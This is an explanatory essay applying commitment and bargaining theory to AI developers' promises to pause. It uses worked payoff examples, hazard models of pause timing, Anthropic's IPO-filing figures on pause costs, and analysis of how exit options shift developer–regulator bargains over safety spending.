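# Credible commitment to AI safety when pausing is costly

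## What makes a promise to pause believable

A commitment to pause is an AI developer's statement that it will halt some part of its work if a stated danger appears, most often if a new system fails a safety test. Several companies that train the most capable systems have published such statements since 2023, in documents they call safety frameworks. Anthropic at first pledged to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents that the company later replaced this pledge with one that lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Governments can make a matching threat to suspend a system that falls short.

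Most written commitments to pause AI development are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had a policy of halting development when safeguards prove insufficient. Four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, even if they grew somewhat less as a result. Three days later, Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry, and called this the critical barrier. Better wording would not remove it. In economics, this kind of trust has a fairly exact meaning, and it depends less on the speaker's honesty than one might expect.

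### The parties and what they dispute

The developer decides what to build, when to test it and when to release it. Rival companies could take its customers if it stopped. A regulator sets rules and may have the power to enforce them. A government can also be a customer, with a contract and an interest in getting the system soon.

These parties argue over safety spending and the release standard. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that go into making a system safe instead of more capable or more profitable. The release standard is the test a system must pass before the developer may release it or use it internally. A stricter standard usually takes more spending to meet, so the two tend to come up together.

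The United States has not settled how much power a regulator can use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, includes an emergency shutdown authority, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #179 Part 2*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

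While a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) concludes that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that a slowdown would be safer. In an open letter reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of AI companies also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

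### Plans that stop being best

A commitment is a statement of what one will do later, made to change what others do now. It is credible if carrying it out will be the speaker's best choice when the time comes. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice today but no longer the best when it is time to act.

The standard treatment of credible commitment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a flood plain where, from society's point of view, nobody should build. The government wants people to believe it will never pay for dams and levees there, because then nobody would move in. But once there are houses, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so unless the law forbids building, they build, and the army engineers then build the dams.

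In the two-period version of the argument, a government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. The best plan therefore accounts for both the effect of π₂ in the second period and the effect that expecting π₂ has on x₁. By the second period, people have already made decision x₁, so a government that chooses π₂ afresh ignores the effect of expectations. Its new choice matches the original plan only if π₂ does not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect the outcome the government cares about. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a later policymaker who takes the whole future into account does worse than one who could not reconsider, so short-sightedness is not the cause.

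A regulator that threatens to suspend a widely used AI system is in much the same position. The more hospitals, firms and ministries rely on the system, the less appealing a suspension becomes to the regulator, so a developer that expects this has a reason to spread the system quickly. The argument also implies that good faith is not enough to make a developer's own promise to pause believable. People who meant the promise when they signed it may still decide that release is the better choice once they have a finished system that has failed a test.

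### Giving up one's own later choices

The usual remedy comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see that the buyer's incentives have changed, and can now either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

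Schelling noticed that this device has a weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to let the buyer off. A fine owed to a government has the same weakness if the government itself wants the failed system released.

Schelling separated threats that need binding from threats that do not. Someone who says he will cut his price if a competitor does may only be reporting what would suit him anyway. A threat needs binding when carrying it out would hurt the person making it too, as a costly strike over a few cents would. He has an incentive to bind himself beforehand because the threat may work, and then he never has to act on it. If it fails, the binding is his only incentive to act. Both sides would then like to find a way out, so Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat. By that standard, xAI, which develops the Grok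 models, had a poor commitment when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded it. The company said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", which let it avoid a shutdown by judging the risks immaterial or justifiable, or by simply choosing not to act.

Unlike a threat, a promise is owed to the other party in a bargain, who needs it whenever the speaker could otherwise cheat. Schelling's example was the corporation's "right" to be sued, which lets it borrow money and sign contracts, since nobody would lend to a company that no court could reach. He also noticed that large promises and threats are easier to believe when divided into smaller ones. Nobody may believe a donor's threat to end aid altogether, but a donor that cuts aid slightly after each small misuse shows that it will follow through. A developer that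 delays several minor releases after minor test failures would build a similar record.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples, and that his approach reflects microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. His own account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* is consistent with the microeconomic influence. He recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, before his years of work on foreign aid. The criticism is a good reason not to assume that governments and companies read each other's signals correctly. It is a weaker objection to the narrower point about incentives, which one can check case by case with numbers.

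### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its new system fails a safety test, and the system fails. Releasing it anyway would be worth 10 to the developer. Pausing would be worth 4 if its main rival also pauses, and 1 if the rival continues at full speed. These values combine profit and standing, minus any harm to the developer itself. They exclude harm to everyone else, which is one reason a regulator might want the promise.

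| The developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Release, no penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Release, penalty of 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Pause | 4 | 1 |

Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to a developer, while pausing is worth 4 if its rival also pauses and 1 if the rival races. Without a penalty, a promise to pause is not credible, because release is worth more whatever the rival does. A penalty of 7 for breaking the promise reduces the value of release to 3, so the developer does better to pause if the rival pauses, but not if the rival races. If the developer must decide before it knows what the rival will do, and the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 1 + 3p on average, which exceeds 3 only if p is above two thirds. The promise holds whatever the rival does only if the penalty exceeds 9. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI made its own framework depend on rivals in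 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

With the same numbers, a developer might ask for a penalty on itself. Suppose a regulator offers a concession worth 3, such as early permission for a training run, in return for the promise. The developer puts the chance of a failed test at one in five and expects the rival to pause. It would lose 6 by keeping the promise after a failure (10 minus 4), or 1.2 on average, so the bargain is worth 1.8 overall and the developer can sincerely want it. After a failed test, however, it already has the concession and would still lose 6 by pausing, so it releases. A regulator who foresees this withholds the concession. With the penalty of 7 in force, the developer would pause, so the regulator can safely grant the concession and the penalty is never imposed.

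### Pauses, withdrawals and exits

An AI developer can pause training, internal use or release. A pause in training stops it from making a more capable system. A pause in internal use stops its staff and automated tools from running an existing system. A pause in release keeps the system from customers, though the company may go on using it in-house. Each can be partial. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued when Anthropic postponed pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next flagship model in late 2026. Formal models usually treat a pause as a single act. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose between racing and temporarily halting for the sake of safety.

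Withdrawal means taking a released system off a market, or leaving that market. A company could pause training and stop building stronger systems without doing either, and its customers would notice nothing. A promise to do one of these things is little indication that a company would do the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds but did not address removing systems already in use.

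The kind of pause matters because stopping development does not necessarily stop the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a pause as a development speed of zero. The firm keeps the capability it already has and can resume development at any time. In the model, the danger comes from the gap between the most advanced system and the level that safety work can support. As long as that gap remains, disaster is still possible during the pause, and the chance of it falls only as safety work catches up.

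Bargaining theory distinguishes exit options from interim payoffs, which talk of "walking away" tends to blur. An exit option is what a party gets by ending the negotiation for good, and an interim payoff is what it gets while the dispute continues. For a woman selling her house, the interim payoff is the use of the house while she haggles, and the exit option is the price somebody else would pay if she gave up on this buyer. For a developer in dispute with a government over a release standard, income from its older models is an interim payoff, and permanently leaving that government's market is an exit. The 4 and the 1 in the example are interim payoffs as long as the developer can still settle and resume. A company that takes a product off the market for a month while talks continue has not exited, because the negotiation has not ended.

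### Why an available pause cuts both ways

A developer that can pause can also use pausing as a threat. Suppose a government customer wants the failed system at once and the developer insists on its release standard. If the developer could not pause, it would have to hand over the system or end the relationship. Because it can, it has the option of threatening to stop work until the customer accepts the standard. Without the penalty, the customer can ignore this threat, because giving in is worth 10 to the developer and stopping is worth at most 4. If the developer owes 7 for releasing a failed system, regardless of who asked for it, giving in is worth 3 and stopping is worth 4 when the rival also pauses. The penalty that made the promise credible therefore makes the threat credible too. However, the customer can respond by finding a rival that will race. Stopping is then worth only 1, less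 than giving in, so the threat is no longer credible.

A developer that can pause also faces the awkward question of why it hasn't. The leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but their proposals depend on mutual action and, to an extent, on regulation. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that anyone who shares the fear of catastrophe would naturally be astonished that people who sincerely hold it are still building at full speed. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi argues that the burden of proof is on the builders, who need "a damn good reason" to continue.

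In the example, an observer who sees the developer release the failed system learns that the developer preferred release to a pause. The developer may think the danger is smaller than its public statements suggest, or it may find the 10 too attractive. It may also expect the rival to race, and with the penalty in force, the observer can infer that the developer put the chance of the rival pausing below two thirds. Developers tend to cite the rival as their reason. The essayist Scott Alexander develops this defence more fully in arguing against "SURA", his label for the demand to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. If a global pause fails, he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety. But a company interested only in the 10 could offer the same defence, and its conduct up to the release would look much the same.

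A developer could try a short pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops first and resumes training if others do not follow. Suppose, in the example, that payoffs build up evenly over time, and that the developer pauses for a tenth of the period and then, if the rival has kept racing, releases and incurs the full penalty. It then gets 2.1 (a tenth of 1, plus nine tenths of 10, less 7), or 4 if the rival follows. That beats the 3 from immediate release if the chance of the rival following exceeds about 47 percent, compared with 67 percent for an irreversible pause. However, Irving does not think conditional promises are easy to obtain, because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies seldom do.

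### From the example to a real commitment

Someone who has to write a commitment to pause, or decide whether to rely on one, needs real quantities in place of the invented ones. The work goes in this order:

1. Price the pause: estimate what stopping costs the developer and how much risk it removes, for the particular activity that would stop.
2. Test the exit options: work out what each party would get by ending the dispute for good, and whether it would prefer that to the settlement on offer.
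3. Predict the rivals, since the same penalty can be sufficient against a rival that pauses and useless against one that races.
4. Write the terms: the event that obliges the developer to pause, the conditions that release it, and what it must show before it resumes.
5. Attach penalties that exceed the gain from breaking the promise, and put them in the hands of somebody with no reason to waive them.
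6. Check compliance, which is harder for a pause in training or internal use than for a pause in release, because customers can see only the last.
7. Judge the result by comparing what the developer did with what it would have done had it never made the promise.

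## Estimating what a pause costs and what it buys

The values of 10, 4 and 1 in the worked example were made up. Replacing them with estimates requires comparing a future in which the developer stops a named activity for a stated number of months with one in which it carries on. The cost of pausing is the delayed revenue, the work that computing power and staff would otherwise have done, and any part of the developer's lead that a rival closes. The gain is the safety work that the developer finishes before a stronger model exists.

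The estimate starts with which activity would stop. It then covers the money involved, the risk with and without the pause, and the time a rival would need to catch up. It counts only what differs between pausing and not pausing. A data-centre bill that is due either way is not a cost of pausing, although it may determine whether the developer can afford to pause.

### The cost in revenue, compute and staff

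Anthropic's planned share offering has produced unusually detailed evidence of what a pause would cost. The company, which makes the Claude models, filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported from an earlier draft that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". More than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That share overstates the revenue a delay would lose, since many of those customers would have kept using an older model if the newer one had come later.

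Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts it at $16.8 billion in the third, an increase of about 45 percent. If a three-month pause in release stopped growth for one quarter but drove no customers away, revenue would stay at $16.8 billion instead of growing at the same rate to $24.4 billion, so the pause would cost roughly $7.6 billion that quarter. If growth then resumed at the old rate, revenue would remain a quarter behind its former path and the loss would continue. If customers made up for the delay once the new model was out, the loss would mostly end after that quarter.

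Developers pay for the computing power they have reserved even when they don't use it. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer that also rents out capacity, about $3.1 billion a month once all the rented capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Yeni Şafak put Anthropic's commitments for chips and servers at $417 billion or more, which it must pay however the business performs. Adding this rent to the lost revenue would count the same chips twice. The cost of the pause is the value of the work those chips would have done, minus the value of what they do instead. Chips moved from training to serving customers may earn money immediately, while idle chips produce nothing.

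However, the rent matters for Anthropic's survival. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company could pay for a pause of a few months, since it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by thezvi's account.

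The effect of a pause on staff is harder to estimate. People who train models may be less productive at safety work, and rivals can hire those who dislike the change. Anthropic listed the loss of key staff among its business risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Internal use of AI increases both what a developer gives up by pausing and what it gains. Anthropic's models now contribute to its research, and the company told investors that progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News reported. In an amended filing, Anthropic said it might soon reach its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" and had not always recognised such acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, though it had not found that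 any current model had crossed the threshold. If models speed up the building of their successors, each month of pause gives up more progress, but without a pause safety teams have less time before the next model arrives. They may need that time to find flaws that a model could pass on to its successors. Anthropic said such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

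A prospectus is partly a sales pitch and partly protection against lawsuits, so Anthropic had reasons to stress its growth and to list every conceivable risk. thezvi thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. thezvi also thinks that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

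### The danger from models already in use

A pause in training leaves existing models in use. Developers may discover some of a model's abilities only after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that Anthropic told investors it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

One can quantify this danger with a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

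The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability moves. A pause postpones step hazard, because the developer still has to take the same steps afterwards, while state hazard continues to build up. A pause in which nobody learns anything therefore increases the total risk, because it adds months of exposure without making any later step safer.

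### A laboratory under a ceiling and a deadline

Gan's model follows one laboratory from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. The laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets half, safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest, so safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said its own share was about 6 percent in a sample week in July 2026.

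Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model. The hazard at any moment is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard before any protection, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability rises. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard.

A regulator promises to cap the hazard and to let no capability level arrive more than twelve months later than it would have at full speed. The twelve-month limit stands in for a rival, whose choices Gan leaves to models of competition among laboratories. The regulator has to set the rules without knowing how productive safety research is.

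Gan's numbers come largely from the worked example of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group assumed that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that outside safety assessments backed by a government cap on risk would reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan modeled those measures as a twelve-month pause at the start and solved for how productive safety research must be to produce the same fall. The answer was that one month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. Because Gan set this figure to produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent, the model is not evidence that a year's pause would achieve it.

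Nobody has measured this productivity directly. Gan's two papers on the subject are single-author working papers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The logic is easy enough to follow by hand and is more useful than the particular percentages.

### Counting the halvings

Before any protection, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole frontier, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The laboratory's safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.

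At the usual safety share of compute, a halving takes about eight months. Moving all compute into safety multiplies that share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74 times, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. At that speed, a halving takes about 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months, calculated from unrounded figures.

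The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay, so the 17.2 months of learning fit. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan's fitted value, the same learning takes 34 months, and the laboratory cannot keep both promises on any schedule. To keep both, productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Even this test is generous, because it assumes the laboratory gives all its compute to safety, which would leave none for building the final model.

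Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, far below the scenario's 75 percent, and reran the scenario with lower probabilities. The required productivity did not change, because Gan sets the ceiling to use up exactly one year of delay and so lowers it along with the hazard. If the ceiling were fixed at 1 percent a month, less dangerous models would need fewer halvings.

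### Learning first, then replaying

In Gan's proposed schedule, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research in the first year. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by the end of that year the laboratory has four times as much. It can then follow its original development path exactly a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the final model arrives in month 30.

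The schedule meets both commitments as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, S reaches 4.74, with 1.96 from the first year and 2.78 from the replay. The 5.8 halvings require 4.05, and the rest covers one more halving, which is needed because advancing at full pace adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. No schedule can work below 0.57 of the fitted value, so the productivity threshold for learning first is within 21 percent of the theoretical minimum.

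The plan gives up only 13 percent of the value of customer services over five years, even though customers get nothing for two and a half of those years. The loss is small because, in the model, compute keeps growing and the final system is far better than the first, so most of the value comes late. A real company would have to survive until then without revenue. For Anthropic, thirty months of the SpaceXAI contract alone would cost about $93 billion at the full rate.

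Better evidence on productivity would reduce the services lost under the plan. If the regulator could rely on the fitted value, the version with the smallest loss would spend 7.5 months learning first and give up 4.1 percent of five-year services. The plan depends more on whether early safety work still protects against later models. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, learning first can keep both promises only if productivity is higher than the fitted value.

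### When a month's pause is worth taking

For a developer with no ceiling to meet, Gan gives a simpler test. Pausing for a month reduces total hazard by m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the total hazard remaining on the planned path, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. The test assumes that the developer then resumes its planned pace.

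At the start, m is 0.086 at the usual safety share, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the first month saves about 0.117 of hazard. That lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly 3 percentage points. The saving depends on what the laboratory does with its compute:

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Hazard saved by a month at the start | Pausing begins to add risk |
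|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 1 | 0.117 | month 15.9 |
| Capability research compute moves to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | month 16.7 |

A pause late in the 18 months increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. In Gan's scenario, tripling the productivity of safety research along the way does not by itself justify delay, although the usual argument for waiting is that stronger models will be better at this research. If half of early knowledge also loses its value, the best start for a twelve-month pause moves to month 9.2, but starting then reduces the remaining risk only from 30 percent to 27.

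The test also shows why a promise to pause should specify how the freed compute will be used. In the first month, moving it to safety research reduces hazard by more than four times as much as giving it to customers, although serving customers brings in more revenue.

### How long a lead lasts

Catch-up time is how long a rival needs to catch up with a developer that has stopped. It can be longer than the rival's lag, because a follower makes some of its progress by learning from the leader. This learning slows as the gap closes, since there is less left to learn.

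Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for two countries. Let G be the capability gap, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG, and the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

For a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, u is about 3.9, so diffusion initially provides about 80 percent of its progress. The follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months after the halt. The rest takes another six months because the follower depends increasingly on its own, slower research. In Gan's fuller version, in which research accelerates, diffusion's initial share is 81 percent.

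However, the twelve-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calculation. The AI Futures Project estimated a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, and Gan calculated how much diffusion would make the two estimates consistent. The required diffusion ranges from 58 to 94 percent, depending on the lag.

The result applies poorly to companies. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Rival AI companies may be closer to that case, and the leader would then lose its lead well before a twelve-month pause ended. Even between countries, the catch-up time shortens as compute grows during a pause, which makes secret advances harder to respond to.

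A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the country-level calibration, a leader that gives 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research does enough to stay ahead indefinitely, though its lead shrinks. If it gives 0.5 percent to capability research and a quarter to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

The benefit of a pause also depends on the rival. If the follower races, capping the leader's monthly hazard lowers the leader's own catastrophe risk but raises the global risk in Gan's calibration, because the follower can catch up at high capability. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk if the danger ends when the first country reaches the final model, but a 79 percent risk if the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too.

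### A price for three months

If a developer with Anthropic's finances pauses both training and release for three months at the start of Gan's scenario and keeps safety research at its usual share, the risk falls from 75 percent at full speed to about 66 percent. A developer that puts the full-speed risk at 10 percent can keep the same productivity and scale down the hazards, and the pause then lowers the risk to about 7.9 percent. Moving the capability research compute to safety would lower it to about 5.9 percent.

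If the developer believes the 10 percent figure and keeps the same safety share, the pause reduces the risk by 2.1 percentage points. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, according to Yeni Şafak. A catastrophe would presumably wipe that out, so the reduction is worth about $32 billion to the company's owners. The lost revenue was about $7.6 billion. On these figures, the pause is worth its cost even if the developer cares only about its owners.

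The laboratory in Gan's model represents the whole frontier. If three companies contribute equally to the risk and only one pauses, the gain falls to about $11 billion at best. After subtracting the lost revenue, a drop of little more than 0.2 percent in the company's value would cancel the rest. Anthropic's valuation had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August as its growth slowed and competition from cheaper models increased. One quarter's revenue is small compared with changes of that size, and the developer's decision depends mostly on whether it expects its rivals to pause too.

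## Testing whether an exit option changes the bargain

A developer that knows what a pause would cost may still have to bargain with a regulator over how much of its income goes into safety. Either side can threaten to end the talks for good. The developer might say it will leave the country's market, and the regulator might say it will never approve the system. In the standard theory of bargaining, having a better alternative often doesn't get a party a better deal, because an exit option changes the settlement only if it is worth more than its holder would get by staying.

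Suppose the system will earn 100 if the developer and the regulator agree on terms for its release. They must divide this between profit, which is all the developer cares about, and safety spending, which is all the regulator cares about. Both know all the numbers, and for now, assume neither gets anything until they agree.

### Two routes to an even split

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain how it relates to later models of haggling. Let q_D be what the developer gets if there is no agreement, and q_R what the regulator gets. Nash's solution is the division, u_D and u_R, that maximises

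(u_D − q_D) × (u_R − q_R)

Because the total is fixed at 100, this product is largest when both parties gain the same amount over what they would have had without a deal. The developer therefore gets

u_D = 50 + (q_D − q_R) / 2

and the regulator gets the rest. With nothing on either side in the absence of a deal, each gets 50. Nash derived the solution from conditions that he thought any reasonable division should meet, without modelling the haggling itself. The formula alone therefore does not settle whether an offer from another country belongs in q_D.

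Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the haggling itself. One party proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. A party that refuses makes a counter-offer in the next round, and this can go on without limit. Neither party can bind itself to a final offer. They settle because they are impatient. A payment of 1 next round is worth only δ today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1.

Let x be the share that goes to whoever makes the current offer. A party that refuses will make the next offer and get x a round later, which is worth δx now. It will accept δx and nothing less, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

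x = 1 / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9, the party making the first offer gets 52.6 of the 100 and the other gets 47.4. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and both shares approach 50, the same as in Nash's solution.

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other outcome can occur if neither party believes a threat that the other would not carry out. Let M be the largest share and m the smallest that a party making an offer could get. The other party can expect at most δM and at least δm from refusing, so m is at least 1 − δM and M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

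The even split depends on both sides being equally patient. With very short rounds, a developer that discounts the future at twice the regulator's rate gets only a third of the 100. Fixed costs of delay change the split more drastically. If each round costs the developer 3 and the regulator 1, a developer that makes the first offer gets 1. If those costs are swapped, it gets all 100. As in pricing a pause, only costs caused by the delay itself count.

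### When leaving is a real threat

Now suppose the developer can end the talks for good and release the system in another country for a profit of 30. The regulator would then get nothing. The developer can leave only after turning down an offer. Let δ be 0.9 and let the regulator make the first offer.

An exit option worth 30 doesn't change the bargain, because the developer would get 47.4 without it. If the regulator offered 35, which is more than the developer would get by leaving, the developer would still refuse, make its own offer in the next round and get 52.6, which is worth 47.4 today. If the developer threatened to leave unless it got more than 47.4, the regulator could ignore the threat, because leaving would get the developer only 30.

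An exit worth 60 does change the settlement, because the developer would leave rather than accept 47.4. The regulator offers 60, and safety spending falls to 40. The regulator has no reason to offer more, because the developer would do worse by refusing 60 and making its own offer. The developer would have to leave the regulator 36, which is what 40 a round later is worth. It would get the remaining 64 a round late, worth only 57.6 today. A developer that makes the first offer gets the full 64, though this advantage also disappears as the rounds get shorter.

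In general, an exit option changes the bargain only if it is worth more than its holder would get by refusing an offer and continuing to bargain, which here is 100 × δ/(1 + δ). Economists call this the outside option principle. It also applies to the regulator. If the regulator could approve a rival's system instead, and valued that at 55, a developer that made the first offer and had no exit option would get 45. If the developer also had an exit option worth 60, no division of 100 could satisfy both, and they would not reach a deal.

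A common shortcut is to put the value of the exit into Nash's formula as q_D, and so give each party its exit plus half of whatever is left. With very short rounds, the two methods compare as follows:

| Developer's exit option | Profit under the outside option principle | Safety spending | Profit if they split the difference | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Worth 30 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
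| Worth 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

A regulator that used the shortcut would concede 15 to a threat that deserved nothing, and 30 to one that deserved 10.

Splitting the difference is right if the talks could collapse for reasons neither party controls. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk of a breakdown, and found that both lead to Nash's solution once the pressure to settle becomes very small. But q_D is what the developer gets during the talks if the parties are driven by impatience, and what it gets after a breakdown if they are driven by fear of one. Suppose an election could end the negotiation at any moment, and the developer would then earn 60 abroad. Each further day of talks is much riskier for the regulator than for the developer, and splitting the difference gives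 the developer 80.

Most disputes involve some of both. If λ is the chance of a collapse per unit of time, ρ the rate at which both parties discount the future, and b the developer's payoff after a collapse, then q_D is λb/(λ + ρ). With b at 60 and λ equal to ρ, q_D is 30 and the developer gets 65. So a regulator facing a threat to leave has to estimate both how likely the talks are to end by accident and whether the developer would choose to end them.

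### What each side earns while they argue

Now suppose the system is already on sale while the two sides argue about its release standard. If the dispute never ended, these sales would be worth 20 to the developer in total, or 2 a round when δ is 0.9. Once they agree, the 100 includes any further sales. The 20 is an interim payoff and belongs in q_D, so with very short rounds the developer gets 60 and safety spending is 40.

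An exit worth 20 would not have changed the settlement. The sales do, because the developer can collect the money while it negotiates and still settle later. Waiting therefore costs it less, so the regulator has to offer more to get its agreement.

If the regulator can suspend sales until the two agree, q_D falls to zero and the developer gets 50. This power therefore raises safety spending by 10. The regulator may never have to use it, since a developer that foresees the suspension will settle on the new terms at once.

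Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, draws the same distinction between permanent and reversible threats in contract law. He discusses a simplified version of a case in which a miner had promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and was worth $8,000 to the farmer. Legal scholars Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison had argued that the farmer could insist on the work and then sell the miner a release for $19,000, halfway between the two figures. But once the soil is back, there is nothing left to negotiate, so insisting on the work is an exit option worth $8,000 to the farmer, and the miner need not offer more than that. The same is true if the miner does the work in stages, as long as there is a last stage.

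A contract for monthly deliveries works differently. Wickelgren imagines a coal company that loses 10 on each delivery while its customer gains 2. With a monthly discount factor δ of 0.9, the deliveries add up to a loss of 100 for the company and a gain of 20 for the customer. The customer can insist on delivery while they negotiate, so the right price for a release is now 60, halfway between the two totals. The company could also break the contract and pay damages of 80, but this option doesn't change the price because settling costs only 60.

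If a regulator can order a single safety test, the most it can get from the developer for waiving the test is what the test is worth to the regulator, however expensive the test would be for the developer. A suspension that the regulator can lift, by contrast, puts pressure on the developer every month it lasts, and both sides still gain from ending it.

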